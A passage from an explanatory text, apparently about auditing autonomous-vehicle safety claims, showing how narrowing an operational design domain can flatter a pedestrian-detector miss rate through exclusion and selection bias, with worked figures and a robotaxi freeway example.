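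Narrowing the ODD reduces misses only if the service changes with it. With the figures used earlier, the shuttle's detector misses 4% of wheelchair users and 0.2% of everyone else, and wheelchair users make up 0.5% of pedestrians. If the company excludes wheelchair users from the ODD, the miss rate in its claim falls from 0.22% to 0.20%, but the shuttle still meets the same wheelchair users and misses as many of them as before. If the company instead excludes lit nights and stops the service at dusk, the misses at night disappear. An assessor can tell the two cases apart by asking for the miss rate over everyone the shuttle meets, inside the ODD or not.

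The claim may not even be true inside the smaller domain. Suppose a detector misses 1% of people in each of the 216 cells, and the company tests it on 20 people per cell. By chance, about 39 cells will contain at least one miss. If the company removes those cells from the ODD, the remaining 177 contain 3,540 people and no misses. These results seem to show with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.09%, but the true rate is still 1%. The company kept only the cells where the detector happened to miss no one, so after any such change it needs new test data for the remaining domain.

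Narrowing the ODD is a legitimate remedy when the vehicle stays out of the excluded conditions and the operator measures the service lost. It is useful to report, alongside the miss rate, the share of requested trips that the service can complete inside its ODD, because that share will fall if a developer shrinks the domain to make the miss rate look better.

Even an exclusion that the operator can enforce may move risk elsewhere. A robotaxi kept off freeways makes the same journey on streets with junctions, cyclists and pedestrians. Waymo's withdrawal from freeways removed the danger to road workers in closed lanes, but whether it made the journeys safer overall depends on the crash rates on both kinds of road.
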